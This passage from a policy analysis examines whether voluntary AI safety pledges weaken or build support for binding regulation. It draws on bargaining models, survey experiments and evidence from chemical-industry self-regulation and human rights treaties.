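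Legitimation could lower the chance further if voters and legislators think the five weeks are better than they are. Researchers have run experiments on people to test how large this effect is. Suppose the chance falls to one in five, and a year later officials ask for more. What they can get depends on whether the company is free to drop its first promise.

| Chance of the law in the second round | Company can drop its five-week pledge | Company cannot drop it |
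|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (unchanged) | 5 to 7.1 weeks | 7.5 to 7.9 weeks |
| 1 in 5 (after the pledge) | 2 to 4.5 weeks | 6 to 6.3 weeks |

The lower figure in each cell is the outcome if the company has all the bargaining power, and the upper figure is the most it would accept. In the right-hand column, failed talks leave five weeks in place instead of none. With a one-in-five chance of ten weeks, the regulator expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 weeks. The company expects to pay 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = $40 million, the cost of about 6.3 weeks.

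In the bottom left cell, the second round is weaker than the first. The company would refuse even to renew its five weeks, because $25 million is now more than the law is likely to cost it. In the bottom right cell, the standard still rises even though the threat has fallen just as far. On these numbers, whether the company can go back on its first step matters more than how much the step reassures people. AI pledges belong in the left-hand column because a company can withdraw or rewrite them. The ratchet does worst when the government eases off as if the promise were permanent but the company can still leave.

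In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company's first step improves welfare if the regulator's only next move is to seek a law. It reduces welfare if the regulator seeks another voluntary agreement, since companies take the first step partly to weaken the threat behind that agreement. These results depend on how the politics works. When Fleckinger and Glachant assumed instead that a regulator's effort could make a law stricter but not more likely, the first step made no difference to welfare. Still, the model suggests that responding to one AI pledge by organising a summit to collect another may do harm.

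### Promising enough to keep opponents at home

Most laws also need a campaign, which takes money and time before anyone knows whether it will work. A company may therefore aim its promise at the people who would run one.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game in three stages. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for more. Then the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Companies that face a threat of regulation cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer gain by organising.

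*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) has a simpler model that fits the testing example. Opponents who organise have a chance *p* of raising the standard from the company's promise to ten weeks. They organise only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the campaign. If the campaign costs them the equivalent of two weeks and *p* is one half, a promise of six weeks is just enough to deter them, because half of the remaining four weeks is two. The company pays $36 million and avoids an expected cost of $50 million. If organising costs three weeks, a promise of four weeks is enough. If it costs five, opponents won't organise even without a promise, so the company promises nothing.

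A company may also make no pledge when campaigns are cheap to organise. If organising costs the equivalent of one week, the company would have to promise eight weeks, which would cost it $64 million, so it prefers to risk legislation.

If the campaign stays cheap, the company's promise depends on how likely a campaign is to get the law passed. At 15 percent, the company promises 3.3 weeks, which is enough to keep opponents from campaigning and costs less than the law would on average. At 50 percent, it promises nothing. At 90 percent, it promises 8.9 weeks, because the law is almost certain to pass if anyone campaigns for it. Lyon and Maxwell concluded that a likelier law can lead to either more voluntary action or less, so a generous pledge is poor evidence of how much a company fears legislation.

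Lyon and Maxwell also explain why companies sometimes promise a lot when no law seems near. A company may not know how easily its opponents could organise. If it puts the effort of organising at either 1.9 or 2.1 weeks, it may promise 6.2 weeks instead of 5.8 to be safe, because the extra 0.4 weeks is small beside what it would lose if a campaign succeeded. Lyon and Maxwell had in mind American companies that were cutting greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. The White House accord of 2026, signed on a day when the vice president spoke against regulating AI companies, could have a similar explanation.

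A weak promise that dissuades opponents from a political fight isn't always bad for them. Maxwell and colleagues found that the result may be further from the social optimum than the outcome of a fight, yet can leave both sides better off once the resources a fight would have used are counted. Opponents could still have fought, but they chose not to because the offer was good enough.

That conclusion rests on two assumptions that fit AI pledges poorly: that the voluntary step is binding, as when a factory has already built cleaner equipment, and that opponents can see what the company actually does. Suppose a company promises six weeks of testing and does two weeks' worth. Opponents would organise if they knew this, since an even chance of eight more weeks is worth four to them and the campaign costs two, but they don't organise if they believe the promise. Decoupling therefore gives the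 company most of the benefit of a six-week pledge for $4 million.

The paper also reports that American companies' releases of seventeen unregulated toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and that releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This supports the idea that companies clean up when they fear organised opponents, but it doesn't show that any state would have passed a law if the companies hadn't cleaned up.

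### Today's effort becomes tomorrow's minimum

Another problem that threatens the ratchet strategy is what economists call the "ratchet effect". Bhaskar (2014) recounts that Soviet planners raised a factory's target after it met or exceeded the old one. A manager who worked hard this year could expect a harder plan next year, and so had a reason to produce less than the factory could.

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who plans over several periods and weighs a bigger bonus now against more ambitious targets later. An AI company deciding how much testing to promise faces a similar choice. Suppose six weeks of testing costs it $20 million a year more than four. This year its customers would reward the longer testing with $25 million in extra business, so six weeks looks like the better choice. But if the legislature then makes six weeks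 compulsory for everyone, the company loses the extra business, because every rival now tests for as long, and it still bears the $20 million cost every year. A company that expects this to happen will promise only four weeks.

The government's ignorance makes the problem worse. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, considered a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is highly productive. A highly productive factory gains by passing for a less productive one. A regulator is in much the same position with an AI company, which knows far better than any official how cheaply it could test. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship in which the other side sees only a company's results, not the ability and effort that produced them, so poor results may mean that the company can't do better or that it chose not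 to.

Freixas and colleagues assumed that the planner can't commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme, which they thought realistic. A planner who could credibly promise to leave targets alone would remove much of the reason to hold back. A legislature would struggle to make that promise credible, since a later legislature can repeal it. Supporters of the ratchet strategy don't want to make the promise anyway, because they plan to use current practice as the minimum for later rules.

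They have also said so in public, so it seems fair to ask whether announcing the strategy defeats it.

The ratchet effect alone probably doesn't keep stronger rules away. In the planning model, the planner can pay more for output at first than would otherwise make sense, so that productive factories show what they can do. A government could similarly favour companies with demanding safety policies when it buys AI services. The effect is also weaker when lawmakers base a minimum on what the whole industry does, since one company's restraint then changes the law less. And a company that can test more cheaply than its rivals may want the future minimum to be high. So companies will probably hold back somewhat, mostly on measures that are more expensive for them than for their rivals. One sign of this would be a company publishing a policy that requires less than its own teams routinely do.

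The threat model creates a harder problem for a ratchet strategist who is candid about wanting the company to sign a voluntary standard and then wanting the law as well. In that model, the company agrees to the standard because the government gives up the law in return. Fleckinger and Glachant treat this exchange as what distinguishes a traditional voluntary agreement from a step a company takes alone.

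With no pledge, the company facing an even chance of the ten-week law expects to pay $50 million. If it pledges five weeks and the chance of the law stays the same, it expects to pay 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 25 = $62.5 million. The pledge saves it money only if signing brings the chance of the law below one in three. A company that cares only about the threat of the law will therefore sign only if it expects signing to lower the chance that much, and it won't sign if it believes the strategist's announcement.

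Companies do have other reasons to sign, such as pleasing customers and staff or getting a say in the eventual rules. Seven of them agreed to the 2023 commitments, whose preamble named binding obligations as the goal. Either those reasons were strong enough, the promises required little enough, or the companies didn't expect the laws to come. The last two possibilities should worry supporters of the strategy.

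### When a pledge may still be worth having

Much of the critics' case depends on how likely the law was to begin with. If the ten-week bill has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, the regulator can expect half a week of testing from it, while the company would accept up to 2.2 weeks to avoid the risk. A voluntary week then gives the regulator twice as much testing as it could expect from waiting for the law. Christiano's remark that the usual alternative to a pledge was less action amounts to a claim that *p*, the law's chance of passing, was low.

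Weak pledges may also result from weak political support for law rather than cause it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which governments may turn to such agreements because opposition has made environmental taxes infeasible. Someone who saw that pledges were common where taxes were absent might wrongly conclude that the pledges had kept the taxes away. Fleckinger and Glachant contrast their own results with a related model in which the government tries for a tax first and offers companies an agreement, with a subsidy, only if the tax fails. In that model, voluntary steps by companies improve welfare, which suggests seeking a law first and accepting a pledge only if that fails.

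The law that passes may not be the one its supporters wanted, either. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, polluters and environmental groups compete to influence the legislature, and a voluntary agreement is more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) adds the realistic assumption that such agreements are generally not legally binding. Under that assumption, they never achieve the best possible outcome, but they can still be better than a law shaped by lobbyists. This is a good argument for pledges as substitutes for law, but it gives less support to the ratchet strategy, which depends on a law eventually passing.

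A pledge could also make a law more likely if the company visibly breaks it. The company that promised five weeks of testing, at a cost of $25 million, saves the whole amount if it skips the tests and nobody notices. If someone does notice, the scandal might raise the chance of the ten-week law to 80 percent, at an expected cost of $80 million. Cheating pays only while the chance of discovery is below about 31 percent. Above that, the company keeps its word even though the pledge itself carries no penalty. If it misjudges the odds and is caught cheating, its opponents are in a stronger position than if it had promised nothing.

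Campos's complaint about the word "unlikely" matters most here. Anyone with access to the records can show that a company tested for three weeks after promising five, but hardly anyone could prove that it had misjudged what was unlikely. Even when a breach is clear, people outside the company have to learn of it, and an auditor's report to the board does not ensure that they will. A company that sees a breach coming might also rewrite the policy first.

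Supporters of the ratchet want law as well as pledges, and each may depend on the other. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars for the view that voluntary approaches are most likely to work under a strong regulatory threat. But somebody has to maintain that threat after the pledge is signed. If the same few advocates negotiate the pledge and campaign for the bill, the months they spend on the pledge's wording leave them less time to find votes for the bill.

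## Experiments on whether voluntary steps weaken support for law

The economists' models show how a voluntary step could weaken demand for law, but not whether it does so among real people. Researchers can test part of this by randomly dividing people into groups, giving one group a short text about companies acting voluntarily, and then asking everyone how much they support regulation. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in their support is probably due to the text.

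Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to environmental programmes that companies have joined voluntarily. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

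The results for activists and officials matter most for the models, because in them a promise works by keeping opponents from organising or by giving a regulator less reason to push for a law. Malhotra and colleagues found that both groups moved in the predicted direction, at least in their survey answers.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Anyone negotiating an AI pledge will usually want all the big developers to sign, so that no holdout can undercut the rest. Full participation probably makes the pledge work better but also makes a law seem less necessary. On this evidence, the White House accord of 2026 might have reassured people more if Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, had signed it too.

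### A mild policy next to a costly one

Behavioural scientists have found a similar effect with a nudge, a mild policy that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Their nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default and let them leave it. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the first experiments, some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers asked about the policies one at a time and varied the order. The table shows the share who supported the tax, including those who wanted both policies.

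| Participants compared | Tax alone, or asked about first | Nudge also available, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants, same design | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online participants, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 321 public policy graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |
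| 379 online participants, order varied | 70% | 60% |

Support fell every time, but the falls in the second, third and last rows were not statistically significant by the usual standard. The second row repeats the first with twice as many people, and the fall shrank from 15 points to about 8, just short of significance. When the researchers pooled their environmental experiments, the overall effect was clear.

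People could support both the tax and the nudge, so those who dropped the tax were not forced to choose between them. When the researchers replaced the green energy nudge with one that enrolled workers in a pension plan, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem.

The researchers found the same effect when they looked separately at policy graduates who had held jobs involving public policy. This group made up more than half of all the policy graduates surveyed.

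Considering the nudge first reduced support for the tax, but support for the nudge stayed at about 86 percent even when participants considered the tax first. This fits some of the economic models, which imply that advocates should seek the law first and settle for the voluntary measure only if that fails. Advocates using a ratchet strategy instead seek the voluntary measure first and the law later.

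In the final experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would achieve little because most carbon emissions come from other sources. Support for the tax in this group was 72 percent, compared with 60 percent among people who had considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge barely differed, at 79 percent with the information and 82 percent without it.

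This is the best experimental evidence for Campos's proposal that companies label their scaling policies as voluntary and admit they are insufficient. It suggests that an honest label could remove much of the damage without driving away the pledge's supporters. However, every participant in that group read the warning just before deciding. Far fewer people see a sentence in the preamble of an AI commitment, and the executives and officials at a signing ceremony have little reason to read it aloud.

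These results may not apply to AI, for two reasons. The experiments tested a nudge, which is a government policy, rather than a promise from a company that people might distrust. The carbon tax would also have cost participants money, which gave them a motive to look for an alternative. When the researchers pointed out that the revenue could be used to cut other taxes, support for the tax rose to 73 percent. Most voters would not expect a safety testing law to raise their heating bills, so they may have less reason to look for an alternative to it.

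### Which promises reassure people

Swiss campaigners had proposed the Responsible Business Initiative, a ballot measure that would have required Swiss companies to meet human rights and environmental standards abroad and made them liable in Swiss courts for damage they caused there. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, ran an experiment on 1,564 people in Switzerland. About 60 percent supported state intervention at the outset. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but the drop was substantial only when the self-regulation was credible.

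*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (Meyer, 2019), a summary published by the researchers' university, describes a November 2018 survey of more than 3,000 citizens. In the survey, 60 percent said they would vote for the initiative and 18 percent said they would vote against it. The predicted yes vote was between 50 and 55 percent in a hypothetical case where companies took strong voluntary measures.

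A drop of 5 to 10 points could decide a close referendum. The initiative eventually won a majority of the national vote but failed because it did not carry enough cantons. The result doesn't show that voluntary measures defeated it, since a long campaign gives people many other reasons to change their minds.

A later Swiss experiment found no such drop. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 voting-age citizens in late 2019 about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about voluntary action, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. Everyone then rated two possible laws on a seven-point scale, one requiring companies to report publicly on their progress and one drastically reducing the use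 of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

Reading about voluntary action made no statistically significant difference to support for either measure in either industry. The largest estimated fall was about a fifth of a point, in support for mandatory reporting by retailers. A true fall of nearly half a point would still be consistent with the data, so the experiment does not rule out an effect.

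Participants' other answers may explain why the effect didn't appear. Those who read about the companies' efforts rated them as stronger, so they had taken in the text. But they didn't think the measures were any more effective at reducing the environmental damage. People may need to believe that a voluntary step works before they see less need for a law, which would also explain why only credible initiatives had much effect in the earlier Swiss experiment.

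If so, a law may be most at risk when pledges improve. A vague promise that nobody believes would leave support for legislation about where it was, but a promise backed by an outside auditor might reduce it, even though campaigners have good reason to prefer an audited promise. This seems to conflict with Malhotra and colleagues' finding that modest programmes were enough to weaken support, although a modest programme may still look credible if the whole industry joins.

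Kolcava also found that the average effect combined different reactions. People on the political left, and people who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary action. People on the right became slightly more supportive, though that change could have been due to chance. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest a risk for campaigners that voluntary action may weaken support for regulation among their most dependable supporters.

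One way to avoid this problem is to write the later law into the voluntary scheme. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of schemes for reducing pesticide use or climate-damaging investments. All the schemes included action by companies, but they differed in their rules on reporting, monitoring and what would happen if the companies missed a government target.

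Participants chose schemes without monitoring 37 percent of the time, and schemes monitored by both the government and campaign groups 60 percent of the time. Public reporting added 13 points compared with confidential reporting. A promise that binding regulation would follow failure by 2025, about five years after the survey, added 18 points. The gain fell to 12 points when the date was 2035 and to 5 points when it was 2045.

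None of the four AI pledges has a trigger like this, and the accord's codification clause is much weaker than even the 2045 version. The experiment can't show that a trigger would prevent forestalling, because participants chose between two mixed schemes and couldn't ask for an immediate law. It does suggest that politicians who insisted on a trigger would have public support, at least in Switzerland.

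### When someone attacks the promise

Supporters of the ratchet hope that a company caught falling short will provoke demands for a law. Kolcava came closest to testing this by having a third group read about the companies' voluntary action and then a magazine-style article that accused them of greenwashing, or exaggerating how environmentally friendly they were. The article on retailers argued that replacing plastic with paper made no ecological sense and let shops make money by easing customers' consciences.

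Participants who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on the seven-point scale than the group that read the neutral text did. But the accusation hardly changed support for regulation. Support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary action, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Support for directly restricting the products did not change significantly.

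Reporting by car importers was a partial exception, with support 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' side. Many people already favoured strict rules on plastic, so the accusation may not have been able to raise support much further. Kolcava concluded that organised campaigns and petitions would hold companies to account more reliably than broad shifts in opinion.

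Accusing a company of greenwashing is different from showing that it broke a pledge. The survey ended in December 2019, a year before the retailers' deadline, so nobody could yet say that they had missed it. The article instead accused them of promising something of little value, which is debatable. Proof of a clear breach might anger people more, but none of these experiments tests that, so the backlash that supporters of the ratchet are counting on remains a guess.

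### How far this applies to AI

A limited search found no experiment that told people about an AI company's pledge and then measured their support for AI law. The nearest work measures what kind of regulation people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented people in seven countries with different combinations of rules, and on average they preferred government authority to private authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

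Survey results are also mixed on whether trust in AI companies is linked to support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a link between trust in the company and support for stronger regulation, but it disappeared after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore affect support mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. If a pledge also makes AI seem less dangerous, it could reduce support for a law among people who have no opinion about the pledge itself. But both results are correlations, and people who already think AI is safe may trust its makers for that reason.

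American polls from autumn 2026 show strong demand for AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12 percent wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74 percent among Democrats, 61 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among independents. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported that distrust of big technology companies crossed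 party lines, which may limit how much their promises reassure people.

Support for regulation had evidently not collapsed by the time Navigator published its poll, three weeks after the White House accord. But support might have been higher without the accord, which many respondents had probably never heard of. If a credible AI pledge lowered support for more regulation by 5 to 10 points, as in the Swiss referendum survey, that support would fall from 66 percent to between 56 and 61 percent, still a comfortable majority. Among independents, it would fall to between 46 and 51 percent. Members of Congress also respond to how much voters care and who is lobbying them, so the reactions of activists and officials may matter more than a few points in a national poll.

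These experiments record what people say within minutes of reading a text, while a bill can take years to pass, and that gap is harder to allow for. The effect of one announcement may fade within a week, or it may build up as companies publish more reports. Researchers studying AI could follow people for longer. They could tell a random half of a sample that the accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, ask everyone whether they support a law requiring audits, and ask again in the spring, once it is known which companies kept their word.

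## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and unenforced treaties

The American chemical industry provides better evidence than survey experiments of whether companies keep their promises, because the experiments only record what people say about a promise. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The US government had collected reports of toxic emissions from individual factories since 1987, so researchers could compare companies that joined with companies that didn't, before and after the programme began.

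### Responsible Care and pollution

The association wanted to repair the industry's reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up certain procedures and employ certain specialists, but let them choose their own targets. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

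Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments leave AI companies to judge themselves in much the same way.

King and Lenox tracked 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its size that made similar products. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8.

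That gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. This test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, the pledge protected its signatories from pressure, as critics expect AI pledges to do. But members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start than they were.

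The main weakness in this comparison is that companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they were finding pollution hard to cut and wanted help, and better if they joined to get credit for cuts they had already planned. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway, and when it joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too. A later change at the Louisiana plant is more likely to come from the programme than from anything particular to that plant.

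Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. Their final estimate, from 3,278 plants, was that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent.

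The method assumes that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana. Such transfers would make the programme look better than it was, so they can't explain the increase.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that policymakers nevertheless recommended Responsible Care as a model for other industries. They also cite Givel, who used previously confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The policymakers' praise is fairly good evidence of legitimation, because the programme had not made its members any cleaner than other companies.

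### Accidents and later law

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again correcting for companies' choice to join. They found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, although even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

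One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and halts production, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. King and Lenox had noted that a programme can spread good practice more easily when the improvement is also profitable for the company. On that reasoning, AI developers should be more likely to keep a promise to protect model weights, whose theft would give their product to a rival, than a promise to hold back a profitable model.

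Responsible Care may also be an example of hardening. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. This pattern is consistent with the ratchet, but it could also have arisen because alarm over Bhopal produced both the promises and the laws.

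The estimate can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison group of similar industries without a pledge. Most large statistical studies measure whether organisations kept their pledges. Researchers usually have to follow individual pledges over decades to find out whether they became law.

### When outside audits became compulsory

Researchers' findings put pressure on Responsible Care. When asked about Lenox's follow-up work, a representative of the programme told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve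 its promise.

In this second step of the ratchet, outsiders exposed a weak pledge and the association tightened it. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and some of their plants. They had to finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

The audits seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

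This may be because the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, but the programme set no level of emissions for them to enforce. The external auditors in the White House accord could end up in a similar position, because the accord sets no threshold for holding a model back.

Audits of this kind sometimes succeed. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical audits were modelled, in which certified facilities cut pollution more than others. Companies choose whether to adopt ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association imposed its audits on every member, including the reluctant ones. The draft also reports signs that certified chemical plants began to improve faster in 2009 and 2010. The effect may take several years to appear, though the published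 average over the whole period was indistinguishable from zero.

### Inspectors and threats

A government regulator backed the American nuclear industry's voluntary programme. The industry's association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and they suggest that voluntary programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders" to work. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so comparing two industries can't show that the regulator made the difference.

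Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied many US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance in practice, and how that depended on regulators monitoring facilities and threatening them with sanctions.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

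The result on threats complicates the economists' bargaining models, in which a company promises more when a law is more likely. Companies may sign because of a threat and then make little effort to comply. Short and Toffel explain the result by arguing that enforcement can either support or undermine an organisation's own motivation to behave well. It could also be a selection effect, because a company that signs without being threatened probably wanted to do the work already. Either way, a regulator has more reason to inspect a company that made its promise under threat.

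By this standard, the 2026 accord has the advantage that its signatories were hardly acting under an explicit threat. Its serious gap is that it gives no government office the job of inspecting them. Officials would also benefit from knowing an AI company's record on earlier promises before accepting a new one, since the facilities that most needed to improve were the least likely to do so.

### Treaties that governments sign and break

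Human rights treaties are legally binding, unlike a company's pledge, but they resemble one in practice because governments that break them face hardly any consequences. United Nations committees collect reports and publish criticism but can't impose penalties. Guatemala ratified its first major human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six of the most important ones by 1992, yet violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

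*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. It measured repression by how severely each government violated people's physical security through murder, torture, disappearance and prolonged detention without charge. Its model related repression to the treaties a country had ratified and its memberships in international non-governmental organisations, controlling for past repression, wealth, trade, democracy and population.

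They expected ratification to have no good effect and perhaps a bad one, and they expected links to international organisations to reduce repression. The data supported both predictions. They call the harmful version "radical decoupling", in which a government gains respectability by ratifying, other governments reduce their pressure on it, and repression gets worse. Critics fear the same sequence from AI pledges.

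The evidence on campaigners is more encouraging for supporters of the ratchet. As more countries ratified the treaties, it became harder for any government to dismiss criticism as interference in its domestic affairs. Activists then used the shared standard to embarrass governments that violated it, in effect supplying some of the enforcement that the treaties lacked.

However, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that this pressure works whether or not a government has ratified. Campaigners here benefit from a norm that many others have endorsed, whereas Schimmelfennig's rhetorical trap depends on quoting the target's own words. An AI company that never signed a pledge could therefore face some of the same pressure as signatories, while the signatories would get most of the legitimacy.

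Here too, countries chose what to join. Growing openness may lead a government both to admit international groups and to stop torturing people, and controlling for democracy can only partly account for that. Reporting probably biases the result the other way, because groups with strong local links discover more abuses, which should make well-connected countries look worse. The study still found less repression in those countries.

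### High compliance with an easy promise

Some more optimistic scholars of international law argue that governments keep most of their treaty commitments even without penalties. One reason they give, according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, is that governments ratify only treaties that already reflect their interests.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may mean little. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. A government has little reason to break a shallow treaty, so its compliance doesn't show that it would keep a deep one without penalties. Deeper treaties are more tempting to break and so need stronger enforcement.

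A deep rule can still be worth more when many signatories break it. Suppose ten AI companies sign one of two rules on testing models before release:

| Rule | Companies that keep it | Extra testing gained |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: one week more than now | 10 of 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 weeks |
| Deep: six weeks more than now | 5 of 10 | 5 × 6 = 30 weeks |

The shallow rule is always followed and the deep rule only half the time, but the deep rule produces three times as much extra testing. Ranking the two by compliance would therefore favour the rule that produces less extra testing.

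The total can also mislead. If the main danger is that a single untested model causes a disaster, the shallow rule might be safer, because the deep rule leaves five companies testing no more than before. The companies that break the deep rule might also overtake those that keep it. And a deep commitment does no good if almost nobody acts on it, which seems to have been the problem with the human rights treaties.

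The depth of a commitment has to be measured against what companies would otherwise have done. A member of Responsible Care, for example, could truthfully report that it had adopted every required practice and still pollute as much as a company outside the programme. The promise AI companies made at the White House in 2023 to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change was also shallow, because it required little that they would not have done anyway.

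### From chemical plants and governments to AI companies

Researchers would struggle to repeat these studies on AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company joins a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Even Microsoft and Amazon, obvious candidates to compare with the six companies in the White House accord, had signed earlier pledges. Outcomes would also be harder to measure. A chemical plant releases a measurable amount of pollution every year, but the disasters that frontier safety frameworks address are rare or have never happened, so a careless developer could have the same record as a careful one for a long time.

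A pledge might work better among frontier AI developers than it did in the chemical industry because there are fewer companies. According to Lenox (2004), *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the central difficulty is that an industry's failure to regulate itself often hurts all its members, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. One of six signatories has more to lose from a shared scandal than one of 160 chemical companies, and can watch its rivals more easily. But frontier developers compete hard to release models first, whereas the nuclear companies that policed each other successfully had less competition and a regulator that could shut them down.

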